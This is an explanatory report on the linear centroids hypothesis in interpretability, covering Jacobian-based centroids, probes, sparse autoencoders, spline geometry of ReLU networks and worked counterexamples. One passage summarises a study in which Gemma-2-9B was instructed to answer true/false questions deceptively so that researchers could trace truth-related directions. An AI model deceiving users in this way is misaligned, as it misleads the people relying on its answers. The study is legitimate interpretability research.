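# The linear centroids hypothesis: what it claims about features in neural networks and how it is tested

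## Features as directions, and why some researchers want another account

The linear centroids hypothesis is a proposal about where to look for a neural network's features. A feature here means a characteristic of inputs that the network extracts and uses to form its output, such as the presence of whiskers for a network that labels photographs of cats. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a network's internal computations to explain its behaviour, mostly look for features among the vectors of numbers that the network's layers output. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose looking instead among vectors that summarise how the network transforms inputs near a given point.

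### Layers, activations and Jacobians

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and passes each resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function. Training sets the weights and biases. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The layer's output for a given input is called its activation. It is a vector with one entry per neuron, and the space of all such vectors is the activation space.

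A layer with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to work by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

At the input (2, 1) the two sums are 4 and 5. Both are positive, so the activation is (4, 5). A partial derivative measures how fast one output changes per unit of change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. The Jacobian is the matrix of all these partial derivatives at one input, with a row for each output and a column for each input. At (2, 1) it is:

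| | per unit of x₁ | per unit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 2 |
| h₂ | 3 | −1 |

Raising x₁ by 0.1 moves the activation to (4.1, 5.3), as the left-hand column predicts. At the input (1, 4), the sums are 9 and −1, so the activation is (9, 0). Small changes in the input no longer affect h₂, and the rows of the Jacobian become (1, 2) and (0, 0). The Jacobian therefore depends on the input. In a ReLU network, it stays constant within a region of inputs and changes abruptly where a neuron switches on or off.

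Large language models have a more elaborate design, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream, because each block of the network adds its output to them and does not overwrite them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, write one transformer layer as two updates, leaving out a rescaling step:

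h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention block moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens and sums their transformed vectors using those weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately and resembles the toy layer above. One matrix expands the vector to a larger number of neurons, a nonlinear function acts on them, and another matrix returns the result to the original width. Many current models use smoother functions than ReLU, so their Jacobians change gradually from input to input. Each block has its own inputs and outputs, so researchers can compute a Jacobian for a single block.

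### The linear representation hypothesis and its tools

The prevailing account of features is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which features are directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) made the phrase popular. If an input has two features with strengths a₁ and a₂ and directions v₁ and v₂, its activation is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂. The features may be complicated nonlinear functions of the input, but the step from features to activation has to be linear. The standard example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". If the hypothesis holds for a feature, the dot product of an activation with the feature's direction roughly measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation changes the network's behaviour accordingly.

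A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal vectors. They record the activation vector h at one layer for each labelled input, then fit weights w and a threshold b so that the sign of w·h + b predicts the label, without changing the network. High accuracy on new inputs means the property is linearly decodable at that layer, though the result depends heavily on how the researcher defines the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that Nanda and colleagues studied, trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

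A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that researchers train, without labels, to reconstruct activations accurately as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each coefficient by the matching direction and adds the results. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a direction has a large coefficient and try to name what those inputs share. Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge this way in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they raised its coefficient, the model wrote more about the bridge.

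These dictionaries usually hold many more directions than the activation space has dimensions. The justification is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. Because the directions overlap, one feature looks like the faint presence of others, so the arrangement works best when few features occur together. Superposition would also explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

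### Readable but unused

Both tools work on the activations of one layer, without reference to what later layers do with them. Suppose a network sorts images by shape, and in one of its layers h₁ tracks the shape while h₂ equals 5 for red images and 0 for all others. The next layer computes y = 2h₁ + 0·h₂. A linear probe on this layer identifies red images perfectly, and a sparse autoencoder would probably give redness its own dictionary entry, since it has to reconstruct h₂. But the derivative of y with respect to h₂ is zero, so changing h₂ has no effect on y, and the layer's activations alone don't show this.

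Walker and colleagues state this as a lemma about ReLU networks. For a network to represent two sets of inputs as distinct features, their activations must separate along linear directions at some layer, but that separation is not enough. A later layer can merge the two sets again if its weights are all zero or its bias is so negative that every ReLU outputs zero. They use the term "spurious feature" for a characteristic that a network extracts but that never influences its output. Elsewhere in machine learning, the term usually means a misleading cue that a network does rely on.

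The worry that probes can find properties a network does not use predates the centroid proposal. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reported controlled tests on synthetic data in which probes recovered a property the task did not require, with high accuracy. A year later, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, in which researchers delete the information a probe has found and check whether the network's behaviour changes. They found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily show how much the property matters to the task.

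In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the directions most aligned with a linear probe for truth also influence a language model's answers. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and decomposed its activations at layer 20 with a sparse autoencoder that had 16,384 directions. They then ranked the directions in two ways: by alignment with the probe's weights, and by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 of the two rankings had 22 directions in common, against about 2 expected by chance. Removing 16 directions that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing a set of equal size that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%.

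The result is less clear-cut than in the toy example. The directions that only the probe weighted heavily still flipped several times as many answers as random ones, so whether this model uses a direction seems to be a matter of degree. When the team ranked directions on half of the data and tested them on the rest, the gap between the shared and probe-only sets shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The comparison also favours the shared set by design, because the team chose those directions partly for their high gradients. This is encouraging for the centroid account, since it suggests that derivatives help to pick out the directions a model relies on.

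Other studies find the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which models output the wrong candidate answer. A probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of these trials, 37 times the chance rate. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could decode hierarchical relations between concepts in all four models tested. The directions had a fair degree of control over word predictions in two Llama models, but their control was often weak in Qwen3 14B. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both this gap and its reverse in vision transformers that count objects. Probes could decode the count from the final-layer vectors for the objects, but swapping those vectors between images did not affect the prediction. Swapping middle-layer vectors did flip predictions, although probes recovered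 little about the count from them.

Tiwari and colleagues and the study of counting transformers both exposed the gap by changing activations and observing the output. Activation-based research can therefore already identify unused directions, but doing so requires further experiments on each set of candidates. Walker and colleagues want to include the network's downstream behaviour in the analysis from the start, through the Jacobian.

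### The case against activations, and the versions of the hypothesis

Unused directions are one of three limitations that Walker and colleagues see in the linear representation hypothesis:

- It abstracts away from individual components such as neurons, layers and attention, so a researcher who has found a direction has trouble linking it to the computation.
- It is unclear whether every linear direction among activations corresponds to a feature, so methods that rest on the hypothesis are liable to pick out spurious ones.
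- Researchers apply it to each activation space separately, and must then work out how the features of one part of the network relate to those of another.

These claims come from the proposers themselves, and the complaints about components and separate layers can be disputed, since Barez and colleagues describe tools that address both. Cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, break the outputs of MLP blocks into interpretable units and let researchers trace how those units feed into one another. Crosscoders analyse features across layers.

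Researchers disagree about what the linear representation hypothesis asserts, which affects how widely the complaint about spurious directions applies. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that its meaning varies between papers. Elhage and colleagues wrote that networks represent input features as directions, which could mean all features or only some. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a strong reading, on which every feature that a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak reading, on which some are. There are counterexamples to the strong reading. Engels and colleagues, for instance, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Smith has since written that the essay's title should have said that the strong hypothesis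 is wrong. Lee and colleagues object to the weak reading because no counterexample can refute it. Its defenders can always reply that the feature in question is not one of those the hypothesis covers.

Park, Choe and Veitch offered three further definitions in 2024, built on word pairs such as "king" and "queen". A concept could count as linearly represented if the differences between the paired words all lie in one shared subspace, if a linear probe can measure the concept, or if adding a vector can change it. They proved that a suitable choice of inner product unites the three definitions, but the proof covers only the network's final layer. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this discrepancy as an open problem. Two other papers from 2026 also divide the hypothesis. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group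 Action*, Yao, Li and Liu argue that the vector added to an activation and the vector used to read it are different mathematical objects, which transform differently under a change of coordinates. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng separate the claim that activations embed features linearly from the claim that a linear decoder can recover them.

The survey's most important distinction for the centroid proposal is between forming a representation and using it. A model forms a linear representation of a feature if a linear map can recover the feature from the activation, which a good probe can establish. The model uses that representation if changing it changes the output in the corresponding way, which takes an intervention to show. Lee and colleagues ask researchers to specify which of these they mean whenever they claim linear representation, and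 for which model, layer, feature and data.

The complaint about spurious directions applies fully to claims of formation. It applies much less to Barez and colleagues, who count something as a feature only if it is causally relevant to the concept's expression. By their definition, the redness direction in the toy network was never a feature. The remaining dispute with them is a practical one about which vectors researchers should search to find the directions that a network uses.

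In response, Walker and colleagues propose the linear centroids hypothesis, that a deep network represents its features as linear directions in its centroid spaces. They define a centroid as the sum of the rows of a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, which they compute for a chosen part of the network at a single input. This is easy to confuse with the more familiar meaning of the word. In *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, a post about grouping similar activations, a centroid is the mean of the activations in a group.

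## What a centroid is and what the hypothesis says

Centroids come from research on the geometry of ReLU networks that began several years before the hypothesis. The geometry is easiest to see in a single small layer. Adding a third neuron to the two-neuron layer from the previous section gives:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 4)

The neurons' weight vectors are w₁ = (1, 2), w₂ = (3, −1) and w₃ = (−2, 1). The first two neurons have no bias, and the third has a bias of 4.

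### Linear regions and local experts

A neuron switches on or off where the sum inside its ReLU equals zero. In a layer with two inputs, those points form a straight line, and with more inputs they form a hyperplane. The third neuron's line is x₂ = 2x₁ − 4. The three lines cut the plane into seven pieces, called the layer's linear regions. Within any one region, the set of neurons that are on stays the same.

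Within a region, the layer acts as one affine map, multiplying the input by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector. Around the input (2, 1), all three neurons are on, so the ReLUs change nothing and the layer outputs the three sums. At (3, 1), on the other side of the third neuron's line, the third sum is −1, so the affine map there has zeros in its third row. The two maps agree on the line, so the output doesn't jump there.

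In a deeper network, the second layer's neurons have hyperplanes too, but these lie in the space of first-layer activations. Traced back to the network's input, such a boundary is straight inside each first-layer region and can bend where it enters another, because a different affine map then connects the input to the second layer. Each further layer subdivides the regions in this way. Within one of the final regions, the whole network multiplies its input by the matrix

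A = D_L W_L ⋯ D₂W₂ D₁W₁

and adds a constant vector. Here W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on in that region and a 0 for every neuron that is off.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, placed these facts within the theory of splines, which are functions assembled from simple pieces. They start from the fact that a ReLU neuron outputs the larger of two affine functions, w·x + b and 0. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, has the same form. They call a layer built this way a max-affine spline operator, and they proved that a large class of networks, including convolutional and residual ones, can be written as compositions of such layers. The composition is usually not max-affine, because a maximum of affine functions is always convex and a negative weight in the next layer can make the result non-convex.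 The whole network is still continuous and piecewise affine, so it still has linear regions.

Walker and colleagues call the affine map that a network applies within one region a "local expert". The experts share all their weights, rather than each having its own parameters. A layer of 100 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns, and the maps for all of them are built from the same 100 weight vectors. In *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019), Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues proved that changing one neuron's parameters generally alters many regions at once. They also counted the images in each region of standard image classifiers and found no two in the same region at any stage of training. In practice, then, nearly every input has its own expert, so grouping inputs by region would reveal little. Researchers need a way to compare the experts of different regions to find out which inputs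 a network treats alike.

Researchers can also compute the regions exactly, at least on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) divides the slice along the first layer's boundaries, finds where the second layer's boundaries fall inside each piece, and continues through the network. For one layer of 1,000 neurons with about 8,000 inputs, it found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions.

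### Power diagrams and the position of a centroid

A Voronoi diagram divides a space among a finite set of points by assigning every location to the nearest one. A power diagram does the same with an extra number attached to each point. A location x belongs to the cell k for which

‖x − μₖ‖² − radₖ

is smallest. The point μₖ is the cell's centroid and radₖ is its radius, although the number plays the part of a squared radius and can be negative. A cell with a larger radius takes territory from its neighbours. If all the radii are equal, the result is an ordinary Voronoi diagram.

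Balestriero and colleagues proved that the linear regions of a ReLU layer are the cells of a power diagram. The argument is short. Take any on/off pattern q, with qᵢ = 1 if neuron i counts as on and 0 otherwise, and add up the sums of the neurons it marks as on:

Σ qᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) = μ_q·x + β_q, where μ_q = Σ qᵢwᵢ and β_q = Σ qᵢbᵢ

The total is largest for the pattern that includes every neuron with a positive sum and no neuron with a negative one. That is the pattern that actually occurs at x. Making μ_q·x + β_q as large as possible is equivalent to making ‖x‖² − 2μ_q·x − 2β_q as small as possible, because ‖x‖² is the same for every pattern. Completing the square turns this expression into

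‖x − μ_q‖² − (‖μ_q‖² + 2β_q)

which is the power diagram formula with centroid μ_q and radius ‖μ_q‖² + 2β_q. The centroid of a region is therefore the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on there.

For three inputs to the toy layer, the values are:

| Input | Sums inside the ReLUs | Neurons on | Centroid | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4, 5, 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | (2, 2) | 16 |
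| (3, 1) | 5, 8, −1 | 1 and 2 | (4, 1) | 17 |
| (1, −1) | −1, 4, 1 | 2 and 3 | (1, 0) | 9 |

At the input (2, 1), the formula gives 1 − 16 = −15 for the first region and 4 − 17 = −13 for the second, so the input belongs to the first. At (3, 1), the values are −14 and −16, so the input belongs to the second.

The word "centroid" can mislead, because a centroid is a label for a region and need not lie inside it. In the third row, the region that contains (1, −1) has its centroid at (1, 0). At (1, 0) the three sums are 1, 3 and 2, so all the neurons are on and the point lies in the first region. The formula gives 0 − 9 = −9 for the third region, since the distance to its centroid is zero, but the first region's larger radius gives it a lower value, 5 − 16 = −11. Balestriero and colleagues observed in a trained residual network that the radii come to dominate with depth and push the centroids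 away from their regions.

Setting the formula equal for two neighbouring regions i and j gives the boundary between them:

(μᵢ − μⱼ)·x + (βᵢ − βⱼ) = 0

The difference between the two centroids is perpendicular to the boundary, so the centroids alone determine which way the boundary faces. Its position also depends on the biases, which enter through the radii. Walker and colleagues work only with the centroids and leave the radii for future research.

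### The centroid formula

The sum of active weight vectors is a special case of a formula that applies to any differentiable map:

μ(x) = J(x)ᵀ1

J(x) is the Jacobian at the input x, and 1 is a vector of ones with one entry per output. Multiplying the transposed Jacobian by this vector adds up the Jacobian's rows. In a ReLU layer, row i of the Jacobian is wᵢ if neuron i is on and zero if it is off, so the sum is the same μ_q as before.

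At the input (2, 1), the rows of the toy layer's Jacobian are (1, 2), (3, −1) and (−2, 1), and the centroid is (2, 2). At (3, 1), the third row is (0, 0) and the centroid is (4, 1). Subtracting the second centroid from the first gives (−2, 1), which is the weight vector of the neuron that switched off between the two inputs.

The activation, by contrast, goes from (4, 5, 1) to (5, 8, 0), so all three entries change although only one neuron has switched. If the input instead moves from (2, 1) to (1, 1), which lies in the same region, the activation becomes (3, 2, 3) while the centroid stays at (2, 2). For a single ReLU layer, the centroid depends only on which neurons are on, not on how strongly they respond.

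For several layers, the chain rule carries the later layers' derivatives back to the input. Suppose a second layer computes one output from the toy layer:

y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 3h₃

The centroid of the two layers together is the sum of the active weight vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's weight in y. It equals 2w₁ − w₂ + 3w₃ = (−7, 8) at (2, 1) and 2w₁ − w₂ = (−1, 5) at (3, 1). The difference is (−6, 3), or 3w₃. The centroid still moves along w₃ when the third neuron switches, but the size of the step is now proportional to that neuron's weight in y. If that weight were zero, the centroid would be (−1, 5) on both sides of the boundary. In this sense, centroids can reflect later computation when activations do not.

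The sum also discards information. For a function with 1,000 outputs, the Jacobian has 1,000 rows, and the centroid reduces them to one. If an input raises one output and lowers another by the same amount, the two effects cancel.

### Sub-components and centroid spaces

In the two-layer example, the centroid depended on the weight of h₃ because the calculation included the second layer. The first layer's own centroid moves from (2, 2) to (4, 1) regardless of h₃'s weight in y. Computing a centroid therefore requires first choosing a sub-component, the part of the network whose Jacobian is taken, which may be one layer, one block or the whole network. The centroid reflects how the network uses a signal only up to the end of that sub-component.

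A centroid has one entry per input of the sub-component, so it is a vector in the sub-component's input space, whereas an activation is a vector in a layer's output space. Two sub-components that start at the same layer and end at different ones have centroids of the same length, but those centroids describe different maps. Walker and colleagues therefore use "centroid space" for the space of centroids of one sub-component, and a network has a centroid space for each possible sub-component.

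The paper's choice of sub-component varies with the experiment. Experiments on small networks that classify points in a plane mostly use the whole network. Those on language models use a single MLP block, in the thirty-first layer of GPT2-Large and the twelfth layer of Llama-3.1-8B. When the sub-component is an entire image classifier, the centroid has one number per pixel value and can be displayed as a picture. Balestriero and colleagues had already noted that such a centroid is a sum of saliency maps, which show how sensitive an output is to each pixel.

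The centroid is the sum of the Jacobian's rows, which equals the gradient of the sum of the outputs. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can find this gradient without computing the full Jacobian. It takes one backward pass starting from a vector of ones, an operation called a vector–Jacobian product. For a block with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the pass produces the 4,096 numbers of the centroid, while the full Jacobian has about 16.8 million entries.

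Walker and colleagues estimate that extracting centroids takes 10–15% longer than extracting activations. Two of their three timings fit that estimate. Centroids took 8.7 seconds and activations 7.8 for the vision transformer DINOv2, and 881 and 771 seconds for a small digit classifier. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, however, centroids took about five times as long as activations (2,329 seconds against 470).

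### Smooth networks and transformers

Only networks built from piecewise affine operations have exact linear regions and power diagrams. Transformers contain several operations that are not piecewise affine, and each deviates from this description in a different way.

The mildest departure is GELU, the smooth nonlinearity that GPT-2 uses in place of ReLU. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, while GELU's rises gradually from near 0 to near 1, with a slight undershoot and overshoot. The centroid of one such layer is still a sum of weight vectors, but each vector is multiplied by the slope at its neuron's current sum. If the toy layer used GELU, its centroid would be about (1.83, 2.08) at (2, 1) and (4.17, 0.92) at (3, 1), close to the ReLU values of (2, 2) and (4, 1). Halfway between the inputs, where the third neuron's sum is zero and its slope is one half, the centroid would be about (3, 1.5).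 The ReLU regions therefore remain approximately, but the centroid changes gradually as the input crosses from one to the next.

Theoretical results support treating smooth networks as approximately piecewise affine. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that compositions of max-affine layers can approximate a network with other nonlinearities as closely as desired, but their proof does not limit how many pieces the approximation needs. Perrett, Wood and Brown (2023), in *A max-affine spline approximation of neural networks using the Legendre transform*, used a different construction, which combines a convex and a concave spline, to approximate whole networks trained on handwritten digits. Each spline had 60,000 affine pieces, one for each training image, and the approximations lost between 0.36 and 1.23 percentage points of test accuracy.

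Many recent language models depart further from ReLU, even inside the MLP block. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, a gated nonlinearity that multiplies two functions of the input. When the gate's input is large and positive, a neuron's output is close to the product of two linear functions. The slope of that product keeps changing even far from any boundary, so the Jacobian does not stay nearly constant over any large region.

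Attention and normalisation also multiply or divide by quantities that depend on the input. Attention weights come from a softmax, a function that turns input-dependent scores into positive numbers summing to one, and normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives the output exactly. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden found that this does not hold for the ordinary Jacobian of whole Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. Golden then held the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors at their current values while taking derivatives, and the resulting matrices reproduced the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Even nearby inputs need different matrices, so Golden describes these models as "pointwise" linear.

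Centroids use the ordinary Jacobian, and Golden's result does not make it invalid. The test leaves out the constant term of an affine map. With that term included, the ordinary Jacobian gives the usual first-order approximation:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

This holds for small changes δ at any point where the network is differentiable, so a transformer has a well-defined centroid at every such input. However, the centroid does not stay the same across any region, so a transformer has no exact power diagram. For transformers, "local expert" means the best affine approximation at one point.

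Some measurements based on neuron boundaries also work for transformers. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, surround an input with a small frame of test points and count the neurons whose sums have different signs at different points of the frame. This count is well defined whether or not the network is affine between the boundaries. In the language model Pythia 160M, it averaged 2,483. Setting the six dominant activations to zero raised it to 3,256, while zeroing six random ones raised it only to 2,518.

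### The hypothesis and its two versions

Walker and colleagues state the hypothesis as follows, using DN for deep network: "The features of a DN are represented by linear directions in its centroid spaces." To look for features under this hypothesis, a researcher chooses a sub-component, computes its centroid for many inputs, and looks for directions along which the centroids line up or separate. A line of centroids need not pass through the origin. On inputs whose centroids line up or separate in this way, the network applies what Walker and colleagues call "aligned" local experts. In the toy layer, the centroids (2, 2) and (4, 1) differ along w₃, which represents the distinction the third neuron makes.

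This wording is from the May 2026 version. The April 2026 version started instead from the boundaries between regions. Its hypothesis was that a feature of a layer is a collection of regions whose boundaries are nearly parallel, meaning that the cosine of the angle between any two of their perpendicular vectors is at least 1 − ε for some small ε. The idea is that a network that has to separate two kinds of input will place many neurons' boundaries side by side along the divide.

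A fourth neuron in the toy layer shows what parallel boundaries do to the centroids:

h₄ = ReLU(−4x₁ + 2x₂ + 14)

The fourth neuron's weight vector (−4, 2) is twice w₃, so its boundary is parallel to the third neuron's. As the input moves right along the line x₂ = 1 from x₁ = 2, the third neuron switches off at x₁ = 2.5 and the fourth at x₁ = 4. The centroid starts at (−2, 4), changes to (0, 3), and then to (4, 1). These three points lie on a line parallel to w₃ because each change subtracts a multiple of w₃.

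The April version proves the general case with the boundary equation given earlier. In a chain of adjacent regions, the difference between consecutive centroids is perpendicular to the boundary they share. Each centroid in the chain is the first centroid plus the differences along the way. If the boundaries are nearly parallel, these differences all point in nearly the same direction, and the part of each that is perpendicular to that direction is at most √(2ε) times its length, or about 14% when ε = 0.01. The centroids therefore lie close to a line.

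A theorem then extends the result to sub-components that begin at an earlier layer, and identifies their features with centroids that form approximate affine subspaces (lines or planes that need not pass through the origin). By the chain rule, each linear region of the earlier layers has its own matrix that maps the centroids back to the start of the sub-component, so a single line of centroids at the later layer can become several lines, one for each region.

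In May the argument runs the other way. Walker and colleagues now put forward the linear directions as the hypothesis itself, and an appendix contains a proposition that centroids on a line imply parallel boundaries. Suppose the centroids of several regions all have the form

μᵢ = p + tᵢd

with a fixed point p, a fixed direction d and a different number tᵢ for each region. The boundary between regions i and j is perpendicular to μᵢ − μⱼ, which equals (tᵢ − tⱼ)d. Every boundary between two of these regions is therefore perpendicular to d, and all such boundaries are parallel.

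The change extends the claim to any differentiable network, including a transformer, because centroids can line up in all of them. Parallel boundaries exist only in piecewise affine networks. In April, the alignment of centroids followed from an assumption about what features are. In May, Walker and colleagues instead assume the alignment and prove its geometric consequence in piecewise affine networks. Neither proof involves characteristics of inputs, such as whiskers, so both versions rely on the hypothesis to connect geometry to features.

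## What the mathematical arguments establish

Walker and colleagues link the geometry of centroids to features, starting from how ReLU neurons divide up activations. Their argument rests on Lemma 3.1 of the May version, which also supports their criticism of activation-based methods. According to the lemma, separating two sets' activations by a hyperplane is necessary but not sufficient for representing the sets as distinct features.

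### The separability lemma

The first half has a short proof. If a ReLU network treats the two sets differently, its neurons' on/off patterns differ consistently between them, so some neuron must be on for one set and off for the other. The two sets' activations in the previous layer therefore lie on opposite sides of the hyperplane where that neuron switches.

The step from different patterns to a single distinguishing neuron does not follow. Consider a layer with the neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and two sets of two inputs each:

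| Set | Input | Neurons on | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | both | (1, 1) |
| A | (−1, −1) | neither | (0, 0) |
| B | (1, −1) | first | (1, 0) |
| B | (−1, 1) | second | (0, 1) |

A and B share no on/off pattern, so their patterns differ consistently. But each neuron is on for one input from each set, so neither neuron alone distinguishes A from B. No line separates the activations either, because A's two activations have the same midpoint as B's, (½, ½), and that point would have to lie on both sides of the line.

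The lemma's conclusion can still hold if a later layer separates the sets. Suppose a second layer computes u = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and v = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), and the network outputs y = u − 2v. The output is 0 for both inputs in A and 1 for both inputs in B, so the line u − 2v = ½ separates the sets in the second layer, although still no neuron is on for all of one set and off for all of the other. If the network instead computes a linear output directly from h₁ and h₂, the sets have different on/off patterns but no layer separates them.

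The April version states the lemma in terms of on/off patterns, and this shorter network is a counterexample to the lemma in that form. The lemma does hold for any distinction that a classifier bases its decision on. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the difference between two logits is an affine function of the last hidden layer's activations. If the "cat" logit is higher than the "dog" logit for every input in one set and lower for every input in the other, a hyperplane separates the two sets at that layer, whatever the individual neurons do.

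The second half of the lemma holds even without the extreme weights and biases in Walker and colleagues' proof. A matrix that maps 1,000 numbers to 10 sends at least 990 independent directions to zero, so an ordinary layer can also discard the difference between two sets. Separation is also easy to get by accident. In 1,000 dimensions, a hyperplane can split 1,001 points in general position into any two groups, so a probe can separate a small data set by meaningless labels.

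Separation by a hyperplane is also weaker than what researchers often mean by a linear direction. Yao and colleagues distinguish several versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the first, the difference between paired activations is roughly the same vector for every pair. In the second, a linear function of the activation recovers the property. In the third, the activation is a sum of feature directions multiplied by their strengths. The lemma supports only the second. For example, the line h₁ = 0 separates the activations (1, 0), (2, 9) and (8, −5) from (−1, 6), (−7, −2) and (−3, −8), but neither group lies along a line, and adding the same vector to every point in one group does not produce the other. The centroid hypothesis is similarly ambiguous, because centroids that a linear classifier can separate need not lie along a line.

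The lemma concerns activations, so connecting it to centroids requires a further claim. In the April version, Walker and colleagues argue that a network uses a distinction only when neurons' boundaries move between the two sets, because the network's behaviour changes at those boundaries. Three short calculations test this claim and the hypothesis that grew out of it. They are original to this report, although the third applies a known property of gradients.

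### Three test cases

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. It is 0 for negative inputs, rises steadily between 0 and 1, and then levels off at 1. With a single input and a single output, the whole network's centroid is just the slope of this function:

| Input | Output | Centroid of the whole network | Centroid of the hidden layer |
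|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x < 1 | x | 1 | 1 |
| x > 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The network's outputs for inputs below 0 and above 1 are as different as its outputs can be, but the whole-network centroid is 0 in both ranges. The two ranges are alike in one sense, since a small change to the input has no effect on the output in either. But the output depends on which range the input is in, so the difference counts as a feature by Walker and colleagues' definition. The hidden layer's centroid does differ between the two ranges. The same problem arises for any output that levels off at two different values, such as that of a sigmoid, which maps its input to a value between 0 and 1.

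The linear network y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ is a counterexample to the claim that using a distinction requires a boundary. Both inputs affect the output, but the Jacobian is (3, −2) everywhere, so the network has one linear region, no boundaries and one centroid. Adding more linear layers does not change this, because each layer also has the same centroid for every input. The output depends on whether x₁ is large or small, but identical centroids cannot form a line or separate the two cases. The example also contradicts the hypothesis itself if the hypothesis covers every feature of every differentiable network. Restricting the hypothesis to distinctions that a network makes by switching between local experts would avoid the contradiction, but it would leave out characteristics that a single expert uses.

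Transformers contain linear paths of this kind. The Jacobian of the residual update h + MLP(h) is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the MLP, so the update's centroid is a vector of ones plus the MLP's centroid. Therefore, the information that the residual stream carries past the block unchanged adds the same vector to every centroid.

The third calculation concerns networks that end in a softmax, as most classifiers and language models do. For K logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

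p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(g(x)), so the probabilities do not change. The centroid of the network up to its logits is the gradient of their sum, and it becomes

μ(x) + K∇g(x)

where ∇g is the gradient of g. GPT-2 has 50,257 logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, so the shift is 50,257 times ∇g.

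Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made the underlying observation that g can change the gradient of a single logit arbitrarily without affecting the loss. They concluded that such gradients are meaningless on their own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) gives an example in which altering an image classifier in this way changes explanations based on its logits but not those based on its probabilities. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, describe a simple form of the change, in which adding the same vector c to the output weights of every class adds c·h to every logit, where h is the final hidden vector.

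The shift can make an irrelevant characteristic appear in the centroids. A classifier with logits (2x₁, 0) has the centroid (2, 0) everywhere. After adding ReLU(x₂) to both logits, the centroid is (2, 0) when x₂ is negative and (2, 2) when it is positive. The centroids now depend on the sign of x₂, even though x₂ does not affect the probabilities. The shift can also remove every feature from the centroids. Subtracting the average logit from each logit makes the logits sum to zero, so the centroid is zero at every input.

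Srinivas and Fleuret asked why gradients in trained classifiers look structured when they could be arbitrary. They proposed that each logit approximates the logarithm of a probability density over images of its class. In their experiments, training classifiers to fit that density more closely made the gradients more structured and more useful as explanations, and worsening the fit had the opposite effect. If they are right, a classifier's centroid is the sum of the gradients of these log-densities, and may reflect what typical images look like more than how the classifier chooses between classes.

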